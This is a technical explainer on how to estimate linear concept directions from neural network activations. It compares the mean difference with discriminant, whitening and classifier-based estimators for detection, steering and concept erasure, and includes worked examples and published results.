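# Choosing an estimator for linear concept directions in neural network activations

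## Concept directions and how they are estimated from activations

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that represents a human concept, such as the truth of a statement or the positive sentiment of a review. Researchers use these vectors to detect whether a concept is present, by scoring the network's activations on an input, and to steer the network's output, by adding the vector to its activations. They have to estimate the vectors, usually from examples that people have labelled. Several estimators are in common use, and they can give very different vectors on the same examples.

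The idea predates large language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in learned word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) put the general claim in its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, writing that networks represent features of the input as directions, and several features at once as a weighted sum of their directions. This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

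### From labelled texts to two clouds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation, h. In Gemma 2-2B, d is 2,304, and in Llama-2-7B it is 4,096. Most work on language models takes h from the residual stream, the running sum of the token's input vector and the outputs of all blocks so far. Networks that process images also have activations, one list per layer for each image. In both kinds of network, h is a point in d-dimensional space.

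In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect countries, ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the closing punctuation. Each statement gives one point, so the true and false statements form two clouds of points. When they projected the clouds onto the two directions of greatest variance, the true and false statements were visibly separated in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. They chose the template so that little besides truth would vary. Ordinary text varies in more ways, and its clouds overlap.

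An estimator is a rule for choosing one concept direction from two clouds of activations, since the clouds alone do not determine it. The direction could be the line between the centres of the clouds, or the perpendicular to a plane that separates them. These can differ a lot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows activations that overlap considerably along the line between the means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 invented entities and 50 real ones, then built one direction from the activations and another from the model's output weights. Both separated invented from real almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was 0.11, so they were nearly perpendicular. This is less surprising in high dimensions. If 100 points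 lie in general position in 2,304 dimensions, some plane separates them under any labelling, so perfect separation on the sample cannot single out one direction.

### Reading and moving

To detect a concept in an activation h with a direction w, one computes the score wᵀh, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The usual measure of how well the score works is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activation with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUROC is 0.5 when the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and 1 when every activation with the concept scores higher than every one without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying w by a positive number does not change it.

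Steering with w means replacing h with h + a·w, where a sets the strength, and running the remaining layers on the altered activation. Steering strongly enough in almost any direction will change something, so a fair comparison must also measure the side effect, which is how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated text.

The w in both formulas is stored as d numbers, but it is a different kind of object in each. In wᵀh it is a functional, a rule that turns an activation into a number, and in h + a·w it is a displacement, a difference between two activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the distinction precise by examining what happens when the coordinates change. For example, if one coordinate of h is converted from metres to centimetres, a displacement of 1 becomes 100, but a weight of 1 must become 1/100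 to keep the score the same. In general, if the new coordinates are Ah for an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a functional w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The two rules agree only when A is a rotation or reflection.

Turning a functional into a displacement requires an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles. People who add a classifier's weight vector to an activation are using the Euclidean inner product, usually without saying so. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this step a "type mismatch" that is valid only if the space has Euclidean geometry. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), distinguished linear measurement of a concept from linear intervention on it, and proposed an inner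 product, computed from the model's output word vectors, under which the two representations coincide.

A trained network has one fixed set of coordinates, and we don't have to change them. Even in those coordinates, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same d numbers will work well both for detecting a concept and for steering the network, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Means and scatter

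Let y be the label, 1 for an example with the concept and 0 for one without. The class means μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the examples with y = 1 and y = 0. The mean difference Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the vector from μ₀ to μ₁.

The means contain no information about the shape of the clouds. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of harmful and harmless prompts, gives the plain reason why shape matters: prompts with the same label still differ in length, wording and rhetorical style, and these differences scatter the activations widely around their centre. The within-class covariance Σ_W records that scatter. If Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two clouds and π is the share of examples with the concept, then

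Σ_W = π·Σ₁ + (1 − π)·Σ₀.

For a unit vector w, wᵀΣ_W w is the variance of the score wᵀh among examples that share a label. The matrix Σ_W is the covariance of all the activations after the two classes are shifted so that their means coincide.

### A linear model of activations

To compare estimators one needs an account of where activations come from. The simplest is a weighted sum:

h = y·v + Σ_j z_j·u_j + noise.

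Here v is the concept's true direction, the displacement that the concept adds to the activation when present. Each u_j is the direction of a nuisance feature, which is any other property of the input that moves the activation, such as topic or language. The coefficient z_j is how strongly the input has that property. The noise has mean zero and no preferred direction. The formula omits a constant term because it would cancel in every difference.

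Three kinds of trouble have a simple form in this model.

*Anisotropy* is very unequal variance across directions. It arises when a few z_j vary far more than the rest, which makes the cloud long and thin instead of round. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) measured a variance of about 10⁻⁸ along one direction and almost 10 along another in the same layer of a small transformer.

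*Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart. Each has an inner product of −½ with the other two, so a score along the first vector drops by half a unit whenever the second feature switches on. This overlap also limits what any linear score can recover.

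A *confound* is a nuisance feature whose average differs between the labelled classes. Write δ_j for the average of z_j with the concept minus its average without. Taking means in the model gives

Δμ = v + Σ_j δ_j·u_j,

so the arrow between the centres equals the true direction only when the δ_j are zero or cancel. Park, Choe and Veitch offer an imaginary case: if French texts were mostly about men, a classifier trained to recognise French could come to rely partly on gender. Marks and Tegmark met a real one. In their city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with how probable LLaMA-2-70B found the text, whereas in the negated versions ("is not in") the correlation was −0.63. A direction estimated from the first set alone may be partly a direction for probable text.

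The weighted-sum model does not fit every concept. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, so that no single direction can represent them. Linearity can also depend on how one defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers for "white piece or black piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but those for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The survey's conclusion that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset seems right. For a two-valued concept like truth, the weighted sum is a reasonable working assumption, and it lets one calculate each estimator's error exactly.

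The "true direction" can mean either the generating direction v, along which activations move when the concept changes, or the direction along which a push changes the model's behaviour. The two can differ because later layers may make little use of what an earlier layer represents, so a claim about behaviour needs support from an intervention. Galeone and colleagues found that the mean difference between invented and real entities had a cosine of −0.06 with a direction for refusing to answer. Adding the mean difference to the activations was meant to make the model decline questions about things that do not exist, but it made refusals rarer. This failed intervention is better evidence than the cosine, which proves little by itself because "this entity is invented" and "refuse" are arguably two concepts. In their other test case, by contrast, a single direction both separated plain JSON output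 from JSON wrapped in code markers and, when added, removed the markers on every query.

### The estimators

The mean difference is the most common way to build a steering vector for language models, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper that applies the same tools to a network for particle collisions. For image networks, *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers instead use the weight vector of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. There are many other options, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) covers nine constructions and a random control. The table lists the main families. Each formula determines w only up to a positive factor.

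| Estimator | Formula for w | Assumption behind it | Quantities to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | Δμ | Nuisance features have the same average in both classes | Two means, d numbers each |
| Linear discriminant (LDA) | Σ_W⁻¹Δμ | Both clouds have the same shape, and the sample shows that shape accurately | Two means and the d(d+1)/2 distinct entries of Σ_W |
| Whitened mean difference | Σ^(−1/2)Δμ, in coordinates where the covariance Σ becomes the identity | A shift matters in proportion to the usual spread along its direction | Two means and a full covariance matrix |
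| Regularized discriminant | (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ | The smallest estimated variances are unreliable | As for LDA, plus the strength λ |
| Logistic regression or SVM | The w that minimizes classification loss + λ‖w‖² | A plane separates the classes, at least roughly | d weights, an offset and λ |
| Principal component of differences | The direction of greatest variation among paired differences h₁ − h₀ | Within a pair, the concept varies more than anything else | The leading component |
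| Sparse classifier (lasso) | The w that minimizes prediction loss + λ‖w‖₁ | A few neurons carry the concept | Which weights are nonzero, their values, and λ |
| Sparse dictionary feature | One or a few columns of D, where h ≈ D·c and c has few nonzero entries | Some learned feature matches the concept | The whole dictionary D, from unlabelled activations, and the choice of columns |

The assumption in the first row is the same condition on the δ_j as before, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states it in nearly the same words. The last column matters because, with d = 4,096, a class mean has 4,096 entries and Σ_W has about 8.4 million distinct ones, while a typical labelled dataset has hundreds or thousands of examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ_W has no inverse, so the LDA formula cannot be computed.

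The estimators in the first, second and fourth rows belong to one family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, move between them by varying λ in the regularized formula. As λ grows without limit, the direction of w approaches that of the mean difference, and as λ falls to zero, w approaches the LDA solution, provided Σ_W has an inverse. Shrinkage, which replaces Σ_W with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity, produces the same range of directions. The choice among these three estimators therefore depends on how much to trust the estimated covariance.

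### A two-dimensional example

Marks and Tegmark described a case where the choice of estimator matters even without a confound. Truth lies along one direction, and a second feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along another direction that is not perpendicular to the first. Pahde and colleagues simulated a similar case with a concept signal along the horizontal axis. With specific numbers, the case is simple enough to work through by hand.

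Let d = 2, with one nuisance feature:

- the concept's direction is v = (1, 0);
- the nuisance direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1, about 53° away from v;
- z has mean 0 and variance 4, and is independent of y;
- the noise has variance 0.25 along each axis.

Because z has the same average in both classes, it drops out of the difference of means. The centres are μ₀ = (0, 0) and μ₁ = (1, 0), so

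Δμ = (1, 0),

which is exactly v. Within a class only z and the noise vary, and they are independent, so their covariances add:

Σ_W = 4·uuᵀ + 0.25·I = [[1.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]].

The top-left entry is 4 × 0.6² + 0.25 = 1.69, and the off-diagonal entry is 4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.92.

Each cloud is a long ellipse tilted along u, with variance 4.25 along its length and 0.25 across. The centres are 1 apart horizontally, but the standard deviation in that direction is √1.69 = 1.3, so the clouds overlap heavily along the line joining the centres. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and, taken alone, carries no information about the concept. But it does carry information about z, and z is the main reason the first coordinate doesn't separate the classes well.

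## The case for the mean difference

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference recovers v exactly, but it is a mediocre detector. If z and the noise follow normal distributions, the distance of 1 between the centres and the standard deviation of 1.3 give

AUROC = Φ(1 / (√2 · 1.3)) ≈ 0.71,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (The √2 is there because the AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of one.) LDA gives a better score on the same data, and people who defend the mean difference don't dispute this. They argue that steering needs the displacement v, and that classifier weights are a poor estimate of it.

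### Filters and patterns

The argument comes from brain imaging, where researchers had mistakenly been treating classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, s + d, and the other records only the heartbeat, d. The best weights for recovering s are (1, −1), because subtraction cancels the heartbeat. The heartbeat sensor gets as much weight as the other, although it records none of the signal, so a surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. The corresponding pattern describes how the sensors change when the signal changes, and here it is (1, 0).

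Every filter w has exactly one matching pattern. Take activations h with their mean subtracted, compute the score s = wᵀh, and write h as a·s plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). The left side equals Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the total covariance of the activations, so

a = Σ_h w / Var(s).

For LDA, this pattern is the mean difference. The total covariance is the scatter within the classes plus a term for the distance between their means:

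Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)·ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying by w_LDA = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w_LDA = Δμ + π(1 − π)·Δμ·(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) = [1 + π(1 − π)·D²]·Δμ,

where D² = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ is a single number. The covariance cancels, and only the direction of Δμ remains.

In the example, w_LDA is proportional to (2.81, −1.92), which is 34° from v and almost perpendicular to the nuisance direction u. The second coordinate gets a large negative weight, even though the concept has no effect on it, for the same reason that the heartbeat sensor gets a weight of −1. Multiplying (2.81, −1.92) by Σ_W gives (1.06, 0), which points along v.

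A common objection to the mean difference is that it ignores variance. The objection is correct for detection, as the AUROC of 0.71 shows, but it mostly doesn't apply to estimating a displacement. A detector needs Σ_W to cancel variation that the concept doesn't cause, and that variation isn't part of the displacement.

Haufe and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, the unregularized classifier's filter had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Two kinds of regularization raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns computed from the same filters reached 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance of each sensor with the label, which is proportional to the mean difference when the label has two values. Dividing each covariance by the sensor's spread,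 which is one way to take variance into account, lowered the correlation to 0.87.

The pattern matches the mean difference exactly for LDA and ordinary least squares, but not for regularized or logistic classifiers. The mean difference also differs from its own pattern when it is used as a filter. In the example, with classes of equal size, the pattern for the filter Δμ is Σ_hΔμ = (1.94, 1.92). This is 45° away from v because most of the variation in the score Δμᵀh comes from the nuisance feature. Converting a filter into a pattern therefore recovers the concept direction only to the extent that the filter isolates the concept.

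### A guarantee for the worst case

The effect of steering also depends on how later layers use the altered activation, which is usually unknown in advance. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI proved that the mean difference is the safest choice in that case.

Suppose the later layers estimate the concept from the activation h by a linear readout η(h) = βᵀh + α, with β unknown. Steering adds a·u to h, where u is a unit vector, and this changes η by a·βᵀu. We want to choose u so that this change has the right sign.

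Belrose assumes very little about β. The readout η must be *admissible*, which means that its average loss against the labels is lower than that of the best constant guess. The loss must be convex, and it must never rise with η on examples with the concept or fall with η on examples without it. The usual classification losses, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss of an SVM, meet these conditions. The labels may be noisy, and the model's own concept may differ from the labelled one, as long as the readout predicts the labels at least slightly.

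**Every admissible β has a positive inner product with Δμ.** Suppose βᵀΔμ ≤ 0. Then the average of η over examples with the concept is at most the overall average, and its average over the others is at least the overall average. Because the loss is convex, replacing η on each example by its class average cannot increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Replacing both class averages by the overall average then never lowers η where the concept is present and never raises it elsewhere, so again the loss cannot increase. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as the original η, so β is not admissible.

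**Every β with βᵀΔμ > 0 is admissible at some scale.** Adding a small positive multiple of βᵀh to the best constant guess changes the average loss, to first order, by a negative multiple of βᵀΔμ, so the loss falls.

Δμ is the only steering direction that raises η for every admissible β. For a unit vector u that points in any other direction, some β has βᵀΔμ > 0 but βᵀu < 0, because two half-spaces coincide only when their normals point the same way. Some positive multiple of that β is admissible, so steering along u could lower the model's estimate of the concept when the aim was to raise it.

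The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. An admissible β stays admissible as it shrinks toward zero, so the effect of a unit push along Δμ can be arbitrarily small. The theorem also doesn't cover side effects, and it assumes that the later layers are linear in h, which is at best approximately true.

The theorem also protects against readouts that a trained network may be unlikely to have. In the example, steering along w_LDA would move the readout β = (1, 2) the wrong way, since 1 × 2.81 − 2 × 1.92 = −1.03. But this β responds mainly to the nuisance feature, and its AUROC is only 0.56. If training has instead made the later layers good at extracting the concept, so that β is close to w_LDA, a push along w_LDA raises the estimate 21% more than an equally long push along Δμ. Belrose notes that when β is known, the best direction is β itself. The theorem is a good reason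 to start with Δμ when one knows nothing about the later layers, but that reason becomes much weaker once there is evidence about them.

### Erasing a concept

Instead of adding a concept, one can try to remove all the information about it that a linear predictor could use. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. One half of the proof uses the Jensen argument again, since replacing each η by its class average gives a constant when the means are equal. A linear edit h → Ph therefore erases a two-valued concept if and only if PΔμ = 0.

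Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least in mean square. It whitens them, projects out the one direction that correlates with the label, and reverses the whitening. For a two-valued concept the formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δμ · wᵀ(h − μ), with w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ / (ΔμᵀΣ_h⁻¹Δμ),

where μ is the overall mean. The vector Σ_h⁻¹Δμ points the same way as Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, so w is the LDA filter up to scale. LEACE thus moves each activation along the mean difference, by an amount that the discriminant measures. The means determine what has to go, and the covariance determines how to remove it cheaply. In the example with equal classes, setting the first coordinate to its mean erases the concept at a mean squared change of 1.94. LEACE erases it at 0.63.

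Adjusting for correlations between features matters in real networks. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B. When they made the class means equal using a method that includes this adjustment, the model's text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which equalizes the means without the adjustment, raised the loss to 3.24. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. Someone who had used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

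Erasing Δμ makes the class means equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC, which depends on ranking rather than average loss. Suppose a score is always 0 when the concept is absent, and when the concept is present it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. A concept that changes the shape of the activation distribution can therefore remain detectable after Δμ is removed.

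### Sampling error

So far Δμ has been the difference between the true means. In practice one has n₁ examples with the concept and n₀ without it. If they are independent and both classes have covariance Σ_W, the estimate has

expected squared error = tr(Σ_W)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where tr(Σ_W), the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total variance over all coordinates. The formula holds because averaging n independent examples divides the variance by n, and the errors of the two means are independent, so their variances add. If the covariances differ, the error is tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀.

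In the example, the total variance is 4.5. With 100 examples per class, the expected squared error is 0.09, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.3, while the true mean difference has length 1. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 900 examples per class.

Computing the mean difference doesn't require inverting a matrix, so it works with fewer examples than dimensions, and poor estimates of small variances do not affect it. Large variances, however, make the estimate less accurate when the sample is small. In the example, 94% of the expected squared error lies along u, so a small sample tends to tilt the estimate toward or away from the strongest nuisance feature, even when that feature is independent of the label. This sampling error is the only part of the variance objection that still applies to steering.

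### Tests on image networks

Measuring how close an estimate comes to v requires knowing v, so Pahde and colleagues used images in which they controlled the concept. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and drew cartoon birds in which a single part, such as a red wing of a given shape, defined each class. They had every image both with and without the concept, so they used the difference between the two versions' activations as the true direction for that image.

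One study compared the mean difference with the weights of an SVM at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The mean difference had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction at every layer on all three datasets, but the SVM separated the classes better. The test somewhat favours the mean difference, because averaging the activation differences over a set of image pairs gives exactly the mean difference of that set. But if the goal is to estimate the displacement that a concept causes, it is hard to see what else to measure against.

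Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to try to correct lesion and X-ray classifiers that had learned to use the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut. They fine-tuned the classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated concept direction, and tested them on images that all contained the artefact. The table gives accuracy on those images, with the best result among four classifier directions (lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and SVM) in the middle column.

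| Network and artefact | Before correction | Best classifier direction | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The mean difference did best in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. However, it lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean lesion images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the classifier directions lowered it by 0.02 at most. For sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in the lesion photographs, the choice of direction made no difference to ResNet18's accuracy on altered images, and the mean difference lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 0.82 to 0.79. Those two networks had relied little on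 the plasters to begin with.

Each class of bird images had only one defining part, so the networks had to use it. As another check, Pahde and colleagues measured how consistently a small step along the estimated direction pushed the class score the same way. The test showed complete dependence on the defining parts in all three networks with the mean difference, but only in ResNet18 with the classifier directions. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

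### Tests on language models

The best-known comparisons on language models date from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. These comparisons are worth knowing mainly because they made the mean difference popular for steering, and because their designs show how easily such a comparison can go wrong.

Marks and Tegmark call a classifier built on the mean difference, Δμ, a mass-mean probe. They used Δμ directly on new kinds of statements, and the LDA version on held-out statements of the kind used in training. The probe classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, but less accurately in the 7-billion-parameter model.

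For the causal test they estimated directions from statements about cities or about the sizes of numbers, and applied them to statements about Spanish vocabulary. The prompt contained two vocabulary statements marked true or false, and the model had to mark a third. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They report the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model marks the false statement true as confidently as it does a genuinely true one (or the reverse). The averages over their four training sets of true and false statements are:

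| Model and change | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large in the smaller model and small or absent in the larger one. Part of it may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it raised that probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For the mean difference, the scaled vector is Δμ. For a probe with weights w, it is the projection of Δμ onto w, whose length is that of Δμ times the cosine of the angle between them. The logistic-regression vector was therefore shorter whenever the two directions differed, so the results don't separate the effect of direction from the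 effect of length.

The strength of the push also complicates comparing directions in a method that Marks and Tegmark built on. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model answer more truthfully by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They considered two directions for each head, the weight vector of a trained probe and the vector between the mean activations for true and false answers. They shifted each head's output by α times the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. That standard deviation tends to be larger along Δμ, because training a classifier favors directions with little scatter. In the two-dimensional example, the same α makes the push along Δμ 2.1 times as long as the push along w_LDA. A fair comparison has to match the lengths of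 the pushes or their side effects instead of α.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem in an experiment on models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in some contexts. The experimenters reflected each activation through the plane that passes through the mean and is perpendicular to the probe's direction. This flips the activation's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so there is no strength to choose, as there is when adding a vector. Across 300 examples per experiment, reflecting along the mean difference changed the output more than reflecting along the other probes' directions, although its effect was fairly small in the middle layers.

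Emneby and colleagues use a newer design with the same advantage. They give Llama-2-7B one prompt about a person born in the 1920s and another about a person born in the 1980s, then replace the first activation's component along a candidate direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move toward the 1980s. They conclude that probes trained without regularization tend to pick out features that fail under intervention, which fits the argument about filters. This doesn't show that the mean difference is the best alternative. A direct test would compare a family of directions between the mean difference and LDA.

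### When the nuisance averages differ

Confounds are a more serious objection than variance because collecting more examples doesn't remove them. They add the terms δ_j·u_j to Δμ, so the estimate converges on the wrong vector. In the two-dimensional example, if the average of z differs between the classes by only 0.5, a quarter of its standard deviation, Δμ becomes (1.3, 0.4) and points 17° away from v.

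The error depends on both how strongly a nuisance feature moves the activations and how well it predicts the label. Haufe and colleagues describe brain recordings in which an artefact is much larger than the neural signal but only weakly correlated with the task. The covariance with the label can then peak at sensors that pick up the artefact. For such data they suggest also looking at correlations, although correlations did worse in their simulation, which had no confounding.

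Worst-case optimality does not protect the mean difference from confounds. Belrose's theorem allows for mislabelled concepts, but it then guarantees a push in the right direction on any readout that predicts the labels, including a readout of the confound. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar when they estimated a mean difference from text that was neither true nor false, with endings to which the model gave either high or low probability. Adding this direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false Spanish statements had an effect of 0.70, nearly as much as the 0.77 from a direction estimated from true and false statements about cities. Among the Spanish statements, truth and probability correlate at 0.95. A large effect on a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

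Using LDA to find the displacement doesn't help, since its pattern is the same Δμ, with the same confounds. A more direct remedy is to choose examples in which the nuisance features balance. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements, whose true versions are usually less probable than the false ones, the effect of the mean difference on false statements rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model. But for reasons they could not explain, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effect in the 13-billion model from 0.71 to 0.26, even though probes trained on the combined set classified the Spanish statements more accurately.

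## The case for covariance correction by linear discriminants and whitening

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference points exactly along v, but using it as a score ranks 29% of pairs wrongly. Another direction ranks only 13% wrongly, and finding it requires the within-class covariance Σ_W as well as the means.

### Fisher's ratio

A score wᵀh separates two classes well when its class averages lie far apart compared with its scatter inside each class. Fisher's discriminant, from 1936, is the direction that maximizes the ratio

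J(w) = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w),

the squared distance between the average scores over the variance within a class. To find the maximum, substitute w = Σ_W^(−1/2)q, where Σ_W^(−1/2) is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is Σ_W⁻¹. The denominator becomes qᵀq, and

J = (qᵀΣ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)² / (qᵀq).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the squared length of Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, and it reaches that value only when q is parallel to Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Undoing the substitution gives

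w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, with maximum J = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = D².

D is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in units of the score's standard deviation. In the example, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (2.81, −1.92)/1.0625, which is (0.83, −0.56) when scaled to unit length. The table compares three unit vectors and gives their AUROCs for normally distributed classes.

| Direction | Distance between means | Standard deviation within a class | Ratio | AUROC |
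| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Discriminant, (0.83, −0.56) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Perpendicular to u, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.87 |

Tilting 34° away from v reduces the distance between the means by 17% and the scatter by 61%. The discriminant is at 87° to u, not quite perpendicular, because over the last few degrees the loss of separation would outweigh the reduction in scatter.

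The gain is also visible without any rotation. Within a class, h₂ predicts h₁ with slope 1.92/2.81 = 0.68, because z moves both. Subtracting that prediction gives the score h₁ − 0.68·h₂, which is the same discriminant up to scale. The class means are still 1 apart, because the concept doesn't affect h₂, but the within-class standard deviation falls from 1.3 to 0.61. Statisticians call a variable like h₂ or the heartbeat sensor a suppressor. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-variable problem of the same form, in which the optimal classifier must put weight on the suppressor whenever the noise in the two variables is correlated.

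The discriminant's advantage grows with the nuisance variance. If z had variance 100 instead of 4, the mean difference's AUROC would fall to 0.55, while the discriminant's would stay at 0.87.

The discriminant can tilt further from Δμ when the variances are more unequal. If κ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_W divided by the smallest, the cosine between Δμ and Σ_W⁻¹Δμ is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). For a round cloud, κ = 1 and the directions coincide. In the example, κ = 17, which allows an angle of up to 63°. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relies on a regime where the two directions are strongly correlated to study one through the other. This simplifies the theory, but one should check κ before assuming that real activations are in that regime.

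### Normal classes with one covariance

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score, including the output of a large neural network, has a higher AUROC than the discriminant. For other distributions, the discriminant may not give the best ranking, because it maximizes Fisher's ratio, which uses only means and covariances.

The proof goes through the likelihood ratio p₁(h)/p₀(h), the density of h among examples with the concept over its density among those without. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio catches the largest possible share of positive examples at any given rate of false alarms. Its curve of hits against false alarms therefore lies on or above every other score's curve, and so does the area underneath. For the two normal densities,

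log p₁(h)/p₀(h) = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹(h − μ₀) = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h + constant.

The quadratic terms hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h cancel, leaving the discriminant's score plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The AUROC is Φ(D/√2), or Φ(1.63/1.41) ≈ 0.87 in the example.

If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms survive and the best score is no longer linear. Among linear scores on normal classes, the AUROC is then

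Φ(wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)w)),

and Fisher's argument gives the maximum at (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹Δμ. This formula gives both covariances equal weight whatever the class sizes, whereas Σ_W weights them by π and 1 − π. So with 50 examples of a rare concept and 5,000 without it, someone who cares about AUROC should average the two covariances equally, at least if 50 examples are enough to estimate Σ₁ at all.

### Least squares and logistic regression

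Many people who have never computed a discriminant have used one. Suppose one regresses the label y on h by ordinary least squares, with an intercept. The slope vector is Σ_h⁻¹Cov(h, y), and Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)Δμ. The identity behind the pattern of the LDA filter, Σ_h w_LDA = [1 + π(1 − π)D²]·Δμ, rearranges to

Σ_h⁻¹Δμ = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ / [1 + π(1 − π)D²].

The slopes therefore point along the discriminant. This follows from algebra alone, without assuming normal distributions. It holds for both sample and population averages, provided the matrices are invertible.

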